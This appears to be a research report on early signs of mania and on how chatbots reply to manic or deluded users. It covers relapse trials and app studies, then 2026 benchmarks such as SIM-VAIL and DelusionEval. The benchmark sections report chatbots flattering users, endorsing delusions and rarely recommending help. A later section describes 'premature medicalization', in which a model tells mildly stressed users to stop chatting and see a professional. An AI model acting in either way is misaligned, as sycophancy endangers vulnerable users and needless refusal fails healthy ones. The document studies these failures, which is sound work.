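*Interventions for helping people recognise early signs of recurrence in bipolar disorder* (Morriss, Faizal and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 11 randomized trials of this kind for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The trials included 1,324 patients, according to *Enhanced relapse prevention for bipolar disorder – ERP trial* (Lobban, Gamble and colleagues, 2007). Among patients who were still well at any given time, those who had been trained were 43% less likely than the others to begin a new episode, with a margin of error from 18% to 61%. Trained patients were also less likely to go into hospital.

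However, only six of the 11 trials supplied data on how long participants went before a new episode. If the other five had disappointing results, the true benefit is smaller. The trials also combined the training with other psychological help, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from learning the signs. Richard Morriss, who led the review, had also worked on the 1999 trial. Gupta, Astill Wright and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Morriss, have published a plan for a new Cochrane review under the same title. They would try to separate the effect of learning the warning signs from that of other therapy.

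### The same training from ordinary staff and from a website

A research psychologist taught the patients in Perry and colleagues' study. The Enhanced Relapse Prevention trial tested whether the training could instead be given by the nurses, social workers and occupational therapists who already looked after patients in northwest England. Among the 96 patients, 46% of those offered the training had a new episode within 48 weeks, compared with 60% of those who received usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance. The first new episode was manic or hypomanic for only 17 people, so the trial provides almost no evidence about mania. The interviewers also found out which patients had been offered the training, which may have influenced their ratings.

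*Assessing Feasibility and Acceptability of Web-Based Enhanced Relapse Prevention for Bipolar Disorder* (Lobban, Dodd and colleagues, 2017) describes a later trial that put the training on a website. This is the closest of these trials to what a chatbot could offer, because people used the website at home without a clinician. The researchers gave 47 people access, put 49 on a waiting list, and followed both groups for 48 weeks. People with access checked themselves for signs of hypomania more often, but the researchers found no evidence that they had fewer episodes or took their medication more reliably.

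The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, especially since only about 15% of people in each group relapsed. The usage figures are more discouraging, because at least half of the people with access never opened the section that helps users list their own signs of high mood, and at least half never opened the final plan. Lobban and colleagues suggest adding human support. A chatbot might get more people through those steps by asking about past episodes in conversation, but that would need its own trial.

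### Phone apps that watch for changes

Maria Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues in Copenhagen have tested app-based monitoring in four randomized trials. Patients rated their mood, sleep and activity each day. In the first three trials, a nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

The first trial, with 67 patients, suggested that the app reduced manic symptoms but prolonged depressive ones. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) followed 129 patients for nine months and found that the app had no significant effect on the severity of either mania or depression, the two outcomes the trial was designed to measure. Patients with the app reported a better quality of life and less stress. In secondary analyses, they had a lower risk of manic episodes but a higher risk of depressive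 ones than patients in standard treatment.

That last result may be a sign of harm. Secondary analyses often produce chance findings, but the first trial pointed the same way. Daily ratings may make some people dwell on how low they feel, a drawback of self-monitoring that *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* also notes. Alternatively, closer contact with a nurse may have uncovered more depression.

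*The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Kyster and colleagues, 2023) summarized the first three trials and set out the plan for a fourth. Overall, patients with the app used more lithium, a standard drug for preventing episodes, but their symptoms were no less severe. The fourth trial (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, March 2026) randomly assigned 201 patients to one of three versions of the app for six months: one with therapy exercises and feedback from clinicians, one with the exercises but no feedback, and one that only recorded mood. The groups did not differ in how much their mood swung from day to day, or in any other outcome.

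Everyone in the fourth trial recorded their mood and attended a specialist clinic, so the trial tested whether exercises and feedback add anything to tracking. It can't show whether tracking itself helps or harms. Patients knew which version they had. That usually makes a treatment look better in patients' own reports, so the lack of any difference is fairly convincing.

*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) pooled five earlier trials in bipolar disorder, including the first three from Copenhagen. People who tracked their mood had slightly milder manic symptoms, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Tracking had no effect on depression.

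Harm from tracking seems uncommon, but few researchers have looked for it carefully. Astill Wright, Rawsthorne and colleagues (2026) brought together seven reviews of mood tracking in depression and bipolar disorder in *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment*. About 2% of participants reported that their mood got worse, 4% felt burdened or stressed, and 5% reported self-harm, though some or all of this may have been unrelated to tracking. More than a quarter dropped out. The researchers recommend tracking mainly for people who have good insight and no current symptoms, unlike a user who already sounds manic to a chatbot, but they rate the evidence for this recommendation as very weak.

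### Why training might do more than tracking

The two sets of trials conflict less than they seem to. Morriss and colleagues also found no effect on the severity of symptoms. The training lengthened the time until the next episode, but Astill Wright and colleagues could not pool results on relapse because too few of the tracking trials measured it. Both approaches may prevent some manic episodes without changing how patients feel in an average week.

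Still, the Copenhagen patients had a diagnosis, treatment and a nurse who would call them, and this was not enough to produce a clear benefit. So even a good detector connected to a clinician may not help. In training, by contrast, patients choose the signs and decide in advance what to do about them, so nobody has to persuade them that the signs matter when they appear.

A care worker told Pontin and colleagues about a patient who becomes ill quickly after two nights without sleep. The patient now texts to ask for tablets and comes in to collect them, and at the time of the interview she had gone a year without a relapse. The warning might not have helped if she hadn't known what the sleeplessness meant and whom to text, or if the tablets hadn't been ready quickly.

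Acting early depends on the service as much as on the patient. *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* recommends that the service ideally see the patient within a week and act on what the patient reports. A team that meets weekly to assign appointments a week or more away will miss the chance to prevent the episode. Patients also raise false alarms, and the clinician should use those visits to refine the list of warning signs. A patient who is met with skepticism may not call next time.

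The patient also has to want to stop the high. Another of Pontin and colleagues' patients said, "I want to go out and enjoy myself," even though she could list her early signs of a high, such as talking faster and not going to bed.

### Treatment after a first episode

Doctors also use "early" to mean early in the illness, after the first episode or the first few. This matters for a user who has never been diagnosed, because a chatbot may be too late to prevent the current episode but could still help that person get treatment sooner.

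*A systematic review of interventions in the early course of bipolar disorder* (Ratheesh, Hett and colleagues, 2023), prepared for a task force of the International Society for Bipolar Disorders, covers 16 randomized studies with about 2,200 patients and nine other studies with about 17,700. Patients taking lithium had a lower risk of another episode than those taking other mood stabilizers. There was some evidence that the same drugs prevent new episodes better when patients start them earlier in the illness. Some trials of family therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy also had good results, but they varied too much for a firm conclusion.

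How care is organized can matter too. In a Danish trial of 158 people early in the illness, patients who attended a specialist clinic after leaving hospital had a 40% lower risk of readmission than those in ordinary outpatient care, according to *A systematic review of specialized psychosocial and complex psychosocial interventions*. In another trial described in the review, group teaching about the illness delayed relapse in people with up to six past episodes but not in those with more.

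These results give doctors good reason to offer effective treatment after a first manic episode. They don't show what happens when someone reaches a doctor a few weeks sooner, because everyone in the trials had already been diagnosed. People who have had few episodes may also do better for reasons other than early treatment, such as a milder illness.

Teaching relatives may prevent relapse better than teaching patients. *Cost–utility analysis of adjunctive psychosocial therapies in bipolar disorder* describes two pooled analyses with different conclusions about which therapies prevent relapse. One found a benefit only from teaching relatives without the patient present, while the other found that family therapy, patient education and cognitive behavioral therapy all worked. If teaching relatives is what helps, a chatbot might do a lot of good by answering a worried sister's questions about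 warning signs, and it wouldn't have to detect anything because she would have raised the subject.

### How much carries over to a stranger

A chatbot that detects possible signs of mania in a user it has no information about has very little of what the trained patients had. It has more to work with if the user has shared a diagnosis and an advance plan.

| What trained patients had | User in a possible first episode | User who has shared a diagnosis and a plan |
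|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis they accepted | No | Usually |
| A short list of personal signs | No, only signs that apply to people in general | Yes |
| Preparation while well | No | Yes |
| A professional who knows them and responds quickly | Perhaps a family doctor | Often, but not at every hour |
| Medication agreed in advance | No | Sometimes |

The short time available is probably the hardest problem. Suppose a user in a first episode has three weeks before losing insight. If the chatbot needs a week of messages to notice a change, two weeks remain. The user then has to accept the suggestion, find a doctor and wait for an appointment with someone who has never met them and may mistake the problem for stress. A few days at each step would use up the two weeks. If the chatbot responds only to obvious mania, the user has probably lost insight already, and clinicians don't offer the warning-sign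 training to people in that state.

Some of the advice carries over to chatbot users better than the medical care does. Patients learn coping strategies such as taking on fewer tasks, putting off impulsive decisions, avoiding alcohol and talking to someone who can bring them back to reality. None of these requires a diagnosis, and healthy people would come to little harm from trying them. But the trials tested these strategies together with a therapist and usually medication, so the results don't show that the strategies work alone. Patients may also be advised to take extra medication, but this requires a doctor's prior agreement, so a chatbot can only remind users of what they and their doctor decided.

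Even a chatbot that reminds a user of their advance plan at the right moment would still rely on a clinic that answers.

### Whether a chatbot's suggestion leads anyone to a doctor

For someone without a diagnosis, nearly all of the medical benefit depends on whether they go to a doctor when a chatbot suggests it. Neither these trials nor OpenAI's published tests examined whether people do. The trials measured episodes and symptoms in patients who were already receiving care.

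A few cases show that chatbots can influence decisions about treatment, though not always for the better. The man who had taken magic mushrooms cited a chatbot's advice when he refused an antipsychotic, and the man who lived near a crisis center at first resented ChatGPT's advice to seek help. If manic users react the same way, some may accept the advice too late to prevent the episode.

One care worker told Pontin and colleagues that patients she had invited to ring her mostly didn't, because they thought they were being a nuisance. One of them became willing to ring after working through the training with her. A chatbot that sends a user to an unfamiliar clinic can't provide that kind of relationship with the person who will treat them.

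Getting more users to follow a chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor could increase early care more than improving detection would. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1,000 users are in the early weeks of a manic episode. The chatbot notices half of them and suggests a doctor, one in ten of those makes an appointment, and half of the appointments take place in time. Then 25 people get early care. A perfect detector would double that to 50. If the chatbot still missed half of the users but four in ten followed its suggestion, 100 people would get early care.

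A company could measure uptake by asking consenting users a week later whether they had contacted anyone. It could also randomly vary whether the chatbot only suggested a doctor or also offered to find a clinic and draft the message. Counting clicks on a link would be easier, but many people who click never book. Users whose mania had worsened would be among the least likely to answer a follow-up question, so the company would also need clinics to ask new patients what had made them come.

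## How current chatbots reply to manic and grandiose users

A chatbot that has joined in a user's excitement is poorly placed to suggest seeing a doctor. In 2026, several research groups published tests of whether chatbots join in, using simulated users or real conversations that had gone wrong. The best models rarely encouraged mania or grandiose delusions, but others often did.

### Simulated mania

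Most of the tests concern delusions. The main exception is SIM-VAIL, which treats mania as a separate condition. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Nature Medicine published the study on August 7, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

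Each SIM-VAIL conversation involves a language model that plays a user, the chatbot under test, and a judge model that scores the replies. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six intents, such as getting approval for a risky action. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations, 162 of them with a manic user. Conversations lasted at most ten exchanges and ended sooner if the model playing the user decided that the chatbot had failed. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects, including flattery, help with risky actions and overall "concerning behavior".

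Three psychiatrists developed the profiles. One manic user believes that rest and caution are for ordinary people. Another, whose friends or doctors suspect mania, wants the chatbot to agree that it is just ambition. A third is thrilled about a sudden career change, a large bet or working without sleep, and wants the chatbot's support.

Concerning chatbot behavior was highest with psychotic and manic users, and it also rose fastest with them over the conversation. It was lowest with users who had OCD. Manic users were especially likely to get bad replies when they glorified their state, played down the danger, or treated the chatbot as a partner in their plans.

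The chatbots differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behavior across all conditions, 1.02, which is close to the minimum. OpenAI's GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but Grok 4 did not improve on Grok 3. Both Grok models behaved much like the others with OCD users but far worse than the others with manic users, so a chatbot's record on one disorder may not predict how it will handle mania.

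Chatbots showed significantly less concerning behavior toward healthy simulated users with the same six intents. This suggests that the manic users' symptoms made the replies worse, although the healthy users also raised milder subjects.

### Replies to grandiose claims

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations with real users, unlike SIM-VAIL, which used invented ones. The conversations come from the Stanford team's chat logs of people who reported psychological harm. The test set contains 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs, and most excerpts are close to 20 messages long. A model reads the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. For the user's following message, it reads the original transcript again, without its own earlier reply. GPT-5.1 then checks the replies for 16 behaviors, including endorsing a delusion and attaching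 grand significance to things such as the user's ideas.

| Model writing the reply | Replies attaching grand significance | Replies endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 45.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 32.1% |
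| Grok 4.20 | 49.1% | 62.3% |

Comparing the other models with the first row makes them look better than they should. The researchers chose these conversations because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so even GPT-4o did much better the second time. The original app may also have added instructions or memories that the test left out. GPT-4o's second result is a fairer baseline. Against it, GPT-5.4 still cut grand claims by about 85%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse than GPT-4o on both measures.

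Newer and larger models weren't always better. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o made grand claims about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly more than the smaller, older Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 also corrected course more often than larger Claude models in Anthropic's test of possibly sycophantic conversations. But DelusionEval left out the consumer apps' system prompts, so Opus 4.7 may do better in the Claude app.

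A grandiose mission can also hide a danger that a model would otherwise act on. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 characters and gave each one matched conversations of 16 exchanges. In one version, the character becomes increasingly distressed and finally hints at self-harm or harm to others. In the other, the same distress comes with a delusion that the character is in a relationship with the chatbot, that the chatbot is conscious, or that the character has a divine mission.

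The weaker models usually gave their worst replies to users who believed they had a divine mission. Aquilina and colleagues scored replies from 0, for not supporting the delusion, to 2, for confirming or building on it. With these users, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.05 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.01, but two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-30B and OLMo-3-7B, averaged 1.36 and 1.45. Once the user hinted at harm, GPT-5.5 and Haiku recommended outside help in nearly every reply, while Qwen and OLMo did so in 3% and 5% of theirs.

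When asked to rate the user's distress, the weaker models detected it about equally well with and without a delusion. But across all three delusions, OLMo recommended help in only 8% of its replies in the final, most dangerous phase, compared with 37% when the user had no delusion. Whether the model comforted the user did not distinguish the two cases. The longer a model had gone along with a deluded user's premise, the less likely it was to recommend help, whereas in conversations without delusions it became slightly more likely to do so. If a user says that God wants them to stop their medication, a model that has gone along with this divine mission for ten messages may treat stopping as part of the story.

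These simulated prophets were suffering, so the near-perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Haiku don't show that either model would respond as well to a manic user who is delighted with the same mission.

### What changes as a conversation goes on

In DelusionEval, adding 100 earlier messages from the same conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had been delusional. It had no clear effect on sycophantic replies, the category that includes grand claims. A hundred messages is far less than Allan Brooks's 300 hours of conversation.

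In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how soon a model detects that something is wrong. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month. The fictional user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, asks increasingly suspicious questions about technology, and gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated each reply, including whether it treated the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem.

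| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days it advised the user to limit or stop using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues sort the models into four groups. Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill very early and told them to leave. The GPT-5.1 models recognized the problem but kept offering their own support. A middle group, including GPT-4o, recognized it late or inconsistently. Others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped build the delusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did become more supportive as the user got worse, but never suggested that the user might be ill.

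The script is about suspicion, so it provides little direct evidence about grandiosity. It is still useful for thinking about mania, because the signs start mild and build up over weeks. But each model had only one conversation, and a second run might have shifted some of these days considerably. The user also ignored all advice, while a real person whom Haiku told to stop on day 3 might have stopped or switched to a chatbot that agreed with them.

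Replacing one bad reply can improve the replies that follow. Weilnhammer and colleagues took about 500 SIM-VAIL conversations and found the first reply in each that scored at least 7 for concerning behavior. They replaced it with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unedited copy of the same conversation, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading. The gain is small on a ten-point scale, but it came from changing a single message. The result adds experimental support for catching the first bad reply.

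In a companion experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply to make it calmer, and the chatbot's reply improved sharply. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, because the chatbot responded to the user's tone as well as to its own earlier words. But the experiments don't show whether the chatbot's replies affect a person's mania, because they measured only how the chatbot changed, and the user was a language model that cannot become manic or recover. The results also combine all five vulnerabilities, so the effect in mania could be larger or smaller.

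### The app, the API and newer models

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, because they can automate the tests. Most people use the app, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT's website with the API. Research assistants copied a simulated user's messages into the website by hand, while a parallel test sent messages through the API to what OpenAI described as the same models. The 14 opening situations included mania, delusions of grandeur, conspiracy theories and amateur science. Testing each situation on two models, through both the website and the API, produced 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each.

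GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behavior through the API as on the website, and the website version recommended outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website version did worse. Testing through the API can therefore make the product people use look more or less dangerous than it is. When researchers retested one API model two months later, its behavior had reversed, although its name was the same.

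On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior per reply as GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back. The simulated users had no history with ChatGPT, because the researchers used its temporary chats. A real user in a manic episode may have months of saved conversations, and none of these tests shows how those affect the replies.

All nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer models. The most recent models in the other studies include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. None of the five studies includes the models that OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) have released since. OpenAI's newest models are probably safer than GPT-4o, given the company's own results and how much GPT-5.4 had already improved. I would not assume that every company's newer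 models are safer, because Grok 4 was no safer than Grok 3.

### Simulated users and automated judges

SIM-VAIL's simulated users were instructed to stay in character while planning messages likely to draw out an unsafe reply. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how often real manic users get bad replies. Someone early in an episode, for example, may spend most of the day asking for help with invoices and mention their new mission only once.

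Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of the user messages, and 80% of the ratings described the message as broadly plausible or genuine. But a conversation can be unusual even if its messages sound real. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* get steadily worse on a schedule, whatever the chatbot does, while a real person might stop to eat, phone a brother or lose interest.

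The same doctors rated how harmful the chatbots' replies were. Their ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with one another's at only 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was weak, so a score for one reply could easily be wrong. Averages over many replies are more dependable, and the doctors' average ratings rose steadily with the judge's scores.

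Few of the doctors stated a specialty, and those who did were mostly family doctors or generalists. The doctors also read one exchange at a time, which made a gradual change in mood almost impossible to see. One of the psychiatrists who designed the study also scored a third of the full conversations, and his agreement with the judge was higher, at 0.73. Microsoft, which employs one of the study's lead researchers, paid for the doctors' ratings. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

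The first version of the paper did not include the doctors' ratings. The *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that one reviewer considered the original findings unreliable without more human validation, and the editors also asked for it. Another reviewer worried that some conversations were stopped before the chatbot might have recovered. Weilnhammer and colleagues then continued these conversations to ten exchanges, and the average score for concerning behavior rose by 0.23 points, so stopping early had not made the chatbots look worse than they were.

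A clinical reviewer pointed out that good therapy for psychosis often involves validating a patient's feelings and treating odd experiences as fairly normal, which a judge might mistake for playing along. Weilnhammer and colleagues count validation as harmful only when, for example, it endorses a distorted belief or discourages someone from getting help. The reviewer also asked whether chatbots should have to do better than an untrained friend, who would often offer the same reassurance. They answer that a chatbot can repeat the same mistake with a great many people, many of whom think it is well informed.

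The choice of judge could also favor some models. In SIM-VAIL, models scored their own replies about 0.9 points lower for concerning behavior than other models did. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was not one of the chatbots tested, and the researchers found no general bias toward models from the same company. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, also simulated the users. When GPT-5 was both user and judge instead, Sonnet's score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9. That is still lower than the other chatbots' original scores, although none of them were retested.

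### Seeing illness too soon

Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost perfectly in *Lost in Delusion*, yet Sterna and colleagues list its behavior as a failure they call "premature medicalization". By day 3 of their script, the user had reported only mild oddities, stress and poor sleep. The researchers scripted this user to become psychotic, but most people who write similar things to a chatbot will not, and some of them would be hurt or annoyed if the chatbot told them to stop talking to it and see a professional.

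A chatbot that told every excited user to see a doctor could do very well on most of the other studies' tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* counts recommending outside help as good behavior, Aquilina and colleagues count it as a safety intervention, and DelusionEval contains only conversations with people who reported harm. Aquilina and colleagues did measure whether replies dismissed the user's emotions. In a sample of conversations with deluded users, Haiku scored 0.71 out of 2 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. This is weak evidence, because their human raters often disagreed about dismissiveness, but it suggests that equally safe chatbots can differ in how kindly they treat users.

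SIM-VAIL includes healthy users, but none is the kind of person a chatbot is most likely to mistake for manic, such as a founder celebrating a successful week or a religious believer with a calling. Weilnhammer and colleagues used the healthy users to test whether chatbots also encourage healthy people's bad habits. These users put off difficult emails, overwork or consider quitting a job. One of SIM-VAIL's 13 measures penalizes treating normal emotions as illness, but the published comparison with healthy users uses the overall score for concerning behavior.

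Aquilina and colleagues came closest to measuring false alarms when they tried to improve the four weaker models. The models became less likely to confirm delusions when they first checked for one and wrote themselves advice on how to respond, but not when they only assessed the user's distress first. However, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly found delusions in 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed, and OLMo missed 80% of actual delusions. A company that added this check to Llama would get fewer confirmed delusions, but the model would treat many distressed users as deluded.

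A better test would pair each manic user with a healthy one who says nearly the same things. Both might say they are launching a company that will change the world and ask for help with a resignation letter. The healthy user has slept normally and planned the move with a spouse for a year. The manic user had the idea on Tuesday and has slept only nine hours in total since then. Suppose chatbot A suggests seeing a doctor to 90% of the manic users and 70% of the healthy ones, while chatbot B does so for 75% and 5%. A test with only manic users would rank A first, although B is much better at telling the two groups apart.

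## Which replies does the evidence support?

A chatbot that could tell a manic founder from a happy one would still have to choose what to say to each. Clinicians largely agree on how to talk to someone who is manic, but most of their advice comes from experience. Researchers have tested little of it, and almost none of it with people who were manic at the time.

### What clinicians advise

NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, recommends calm surroundings and less stimulation for people with mania or hypomania. It also says clinicians should advise them to put off important decisions until they recover, and encourage them to keep up their relationships with the people who look after them.

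Families get similar advice. HealthLink BC's *Bipolar disorder helping someone during manic episode* tells them to answer questions honestly but avoid arguments, debates and intense conversation. Rethink Mental Illness' *How to support someone experiencing a manic episode?* recommends staying calm and creating a quiet environment. SANE Forums, an Australian support site, suggests mentioning something specific, such as lost sleep, then saying "I know you feel ok, but I'm worried about you."

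Avoiding an argument doesn't require agreement. A sister can tell her brother that he sounds happier than he has in months without telling him that the restaurant he wants to buy is a bargain. Even therapists find it hard to withhold agreement. Basco and Rush (2005), in *Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Bipolar Disorder*, warn that therapists, who hope for improvement, can find a hypomanic patient's enthusiasm "very seductive". The patient is often funnier and quicker, and the therapist may agree to several plans before realizing that the new energy is a symptom.

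Therapists also try to slow the conversation down. According to Beck Institute's *Improving self regulation of communication in patients experiencing bipolar episodes*, a therapist whose patient can't stop talking might raise a hand and suggest they both breathe slowly and then take turns. If the patient sends a stream of messages between sessions, the therapist sends one short, polite reply. Patients learn to write their thoughts down and wait until later or the next day to decide whether to share them. Chatbots, by contrast, tend to answer every message within seconds, often at length, and then offer to do more.

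Cognitive therapists also teach patients to wait 48 hours before acting on a big new plan and to ask two trusted people about it first. Watkins (2003), in *Combining cognitive therapy with medication in bipolar disorder*, suggests a longer wait and has the therapist ask, "How many of your ideas still seem good a week later?" Patients don't have to admit that the plan is a symptom to follow this advice, and a chatbot can give it even when it can't tell whether the plan is a symptom.

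Two days is short compared with a manic episode, so a manic person may want the plan just as much when the wait is over. The wait mainly stops impulses, so the two other people have to catch bad plans that outlast it. They should have known the person before the episode began, and a second chatbot shouldn't count as one of them.

### What researchers have tested

The evidence for these rules is indirect. Watkins describes a trial he helped run of cognitive therapy for 103 people with bipolar I who were taking mood stabilizers. Over a year, 44% of those who had the therapy relapsed, compared with 75% of those who had only their usual treatment. The therapy group also spent fewer days in an episode (27, compared with 88). But the therapists taught many things, including regular sleep and how to spot early signs, and their patients got much more attention than the others. The trial therefore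 can't show whether waiting 48 hours works.

None of the patients was in an acute episode when they joined. Watkins considers cognitive therapy unlikely to work during mania. Health.mil's *Psychosocial and Recovery Oriented Therapy for Bipolar Disorder* (2023), a summary of a US clinical guideline, suggests therapy for people who are not acutely manic. A user who first hears of the 48-hour rule in the middle of an episode is in a much worse position to use it than a patient who practiced it while well.

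The advice about rest and sleep has some observational support. In one study that Watkins cites, the way patients coped with early signs of mania predicted how many relapses they had over the next 18 months. Resting and doing less seemed to help, while enjoying the high or making up for lost time did not, though people with milder symptoms may find it easier to rest. In another study, events that disrupted patients' daily routines, including their sleep, were more common in the eight weeks before a manic episode than in eight weeks without one.

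Researchers have also studied how to talk about delusions, though mostly frightening ones. Lüllmann and Lincoln (2013), in *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, asked healthy students to imagine that someone was monitoring their phone and internet connection. A psychology student in a white coat, playing a clinician, told half of the participants that the belief was not real and was a symptom of mental illness. She told the others that she understood their reaction and had sometimes felt watched herself. Both groups got an offer of help.

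The participants who heard the understanding reply were more willing to accept treatment from that clinician and to accept psychological treatment. The groups were equally willing to take medication. Many participants found the illness explanation dismissive or offensive. However, seven participants felt that the understanding reply had confirmed their fears. The risk of confirming a belief is probably greater when the belief is grandiose, because the person wants it to be true.

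*How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues, 2014) reports on 14 recorded first meetings between psychiatrists and newly admitted patients in Rome. Psychiatrists addressed a delusion in 296 passages. In 127 of them, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed. In another 117, the psychiatrist challenged the belief or suggested a different explanation, which sometimes put the patient on the defensive. One patient, asked whether there was the slightest chance of being wrong, replied, "I am not wrong at all." None of the patients had a diagnosis of mania, and the researchers didn't measure whether the challenges did lasting harm.

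An open question can also reveal distress that a debate about the belief would miss. When Isham and colleagues asked a man to tell the story of his experience of being Jesus, he began, "it's ten years of being sad". Patients in that study felt they had too few chances to talk about their beliefs, and careful listening helped them trust the staff.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents seven criteria for replies to users with psychosis, which the researchers wrote with psychologists and psychiatrists. Under these criteria, a chatbot shouldn't confirm, add to or challenge the delusion, and it shouldn't label the belief or the user. It should suggest professional help but give no other practical advice, because nobody has shown that language models can safely advise people with psychosis.

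Two people rated 64 chatbot replies against the criteria and mostly agreed. This shows that the criteria are fairly clear, but not that patients do better when a chatbot follows them. A chatbot that followed the criteria strictly could not question a deluded user's investment scheme or advise the user to wait. That may be sensible if it is clear that the user is psychotic. If it isn't clear, saying nothing about the scheme could cost a healthy or manic user their savings.

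### From the mildest response to the strongest

A chatbot, or the company behind it, could respond to possible mania in at least nine ways.

| Response | Harm if the user is well | Who uses it now |
|---|---|---|
| Stop praising | A missed compliment | Anthropic and OpenAI, as written policy for unfounded beliefs |
| Check the claim | Little, unless it becomes an argument | Chatbots, though inconsistently |
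| Ask about sleep and plans | Brief annoyance, more if repeated | Mainly clinicians |
| Voice concern | Embarrassment or self-doubt | Claude, on Anthropic's instructions |
| Suggest a trusted person or a doctor | Offense, or a wasted appointment | ChatGPT and Claude |
| Slow or pause the session | Interrupted work | ChatGPT, which may suggest a break |
| Alert a chosen contact | A worried friend and some lost privacy | ChatGPT, for suicide and self-harm only |
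| Send the conversation to human review | A stranger reads private messages | OpenAI, before it alerts a contact |
| Call emergency services | Police or an ambulance at the door | ChatGPT may urge the user to call |

**Stopping the praise** has the best support from research on chatbots. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analyzed and the SIM-VAIL experiment both suggest that one bad reply makes another more likely. A chatbot should also leave praise out of its opening line, because an excited user may remember only that line. A research assistant who graded conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noticed that GPT-5, tested through the API, consistently challenged one user's false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them.

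Making a model sound kinder won't stop it from validating false beliefs. Aquilina and colleagues cite evidence that training a model for warmth makes it validate more of them. A reply can be kind about the user's feelings while stating the facts plainly.

**Check the claim.** Allan Brooks began to let go of his discovery after Gemini assessed it, but that is one case, and he may not have been manic. The psychiatrists' recordings suggest that a check can make someone defensive. A chatbot can reduce that risk by checking once, showing its work and not pressing the point if the user objects. It could also start with a neutral question, such as "What makes you believe this is so?" from *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*.

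**Ask about sleep and plans.** In The Carlat Report's *Therapy for bipolar disorder*, the clinician Malliaris says that tracking their mood helps people during mania, when they are less self-aware, but can make depressed people dwell on how bad they feel. This is one expert's view, though there were hints of the same pattern in two of the Copenhagen app trials. This evidence supports asking these questions when someone's mood seems unusually high, and counts against asking everyone every day. The chatbot should ask both how long the person slept and whether they feel tired.

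**Voicing concern and suggesting that the user talk to someone or see a doctor.** The experiment with students suggests that people accept help more readily from someone who shows understanding than from someone who tells them they are ill. A chatbot can also ask what advice the user would give a friend with the same problem, a question Basco and Rush suggest asking patients. A user who would tell the friend to sleep on it may accept that advice more easily because it is their own.

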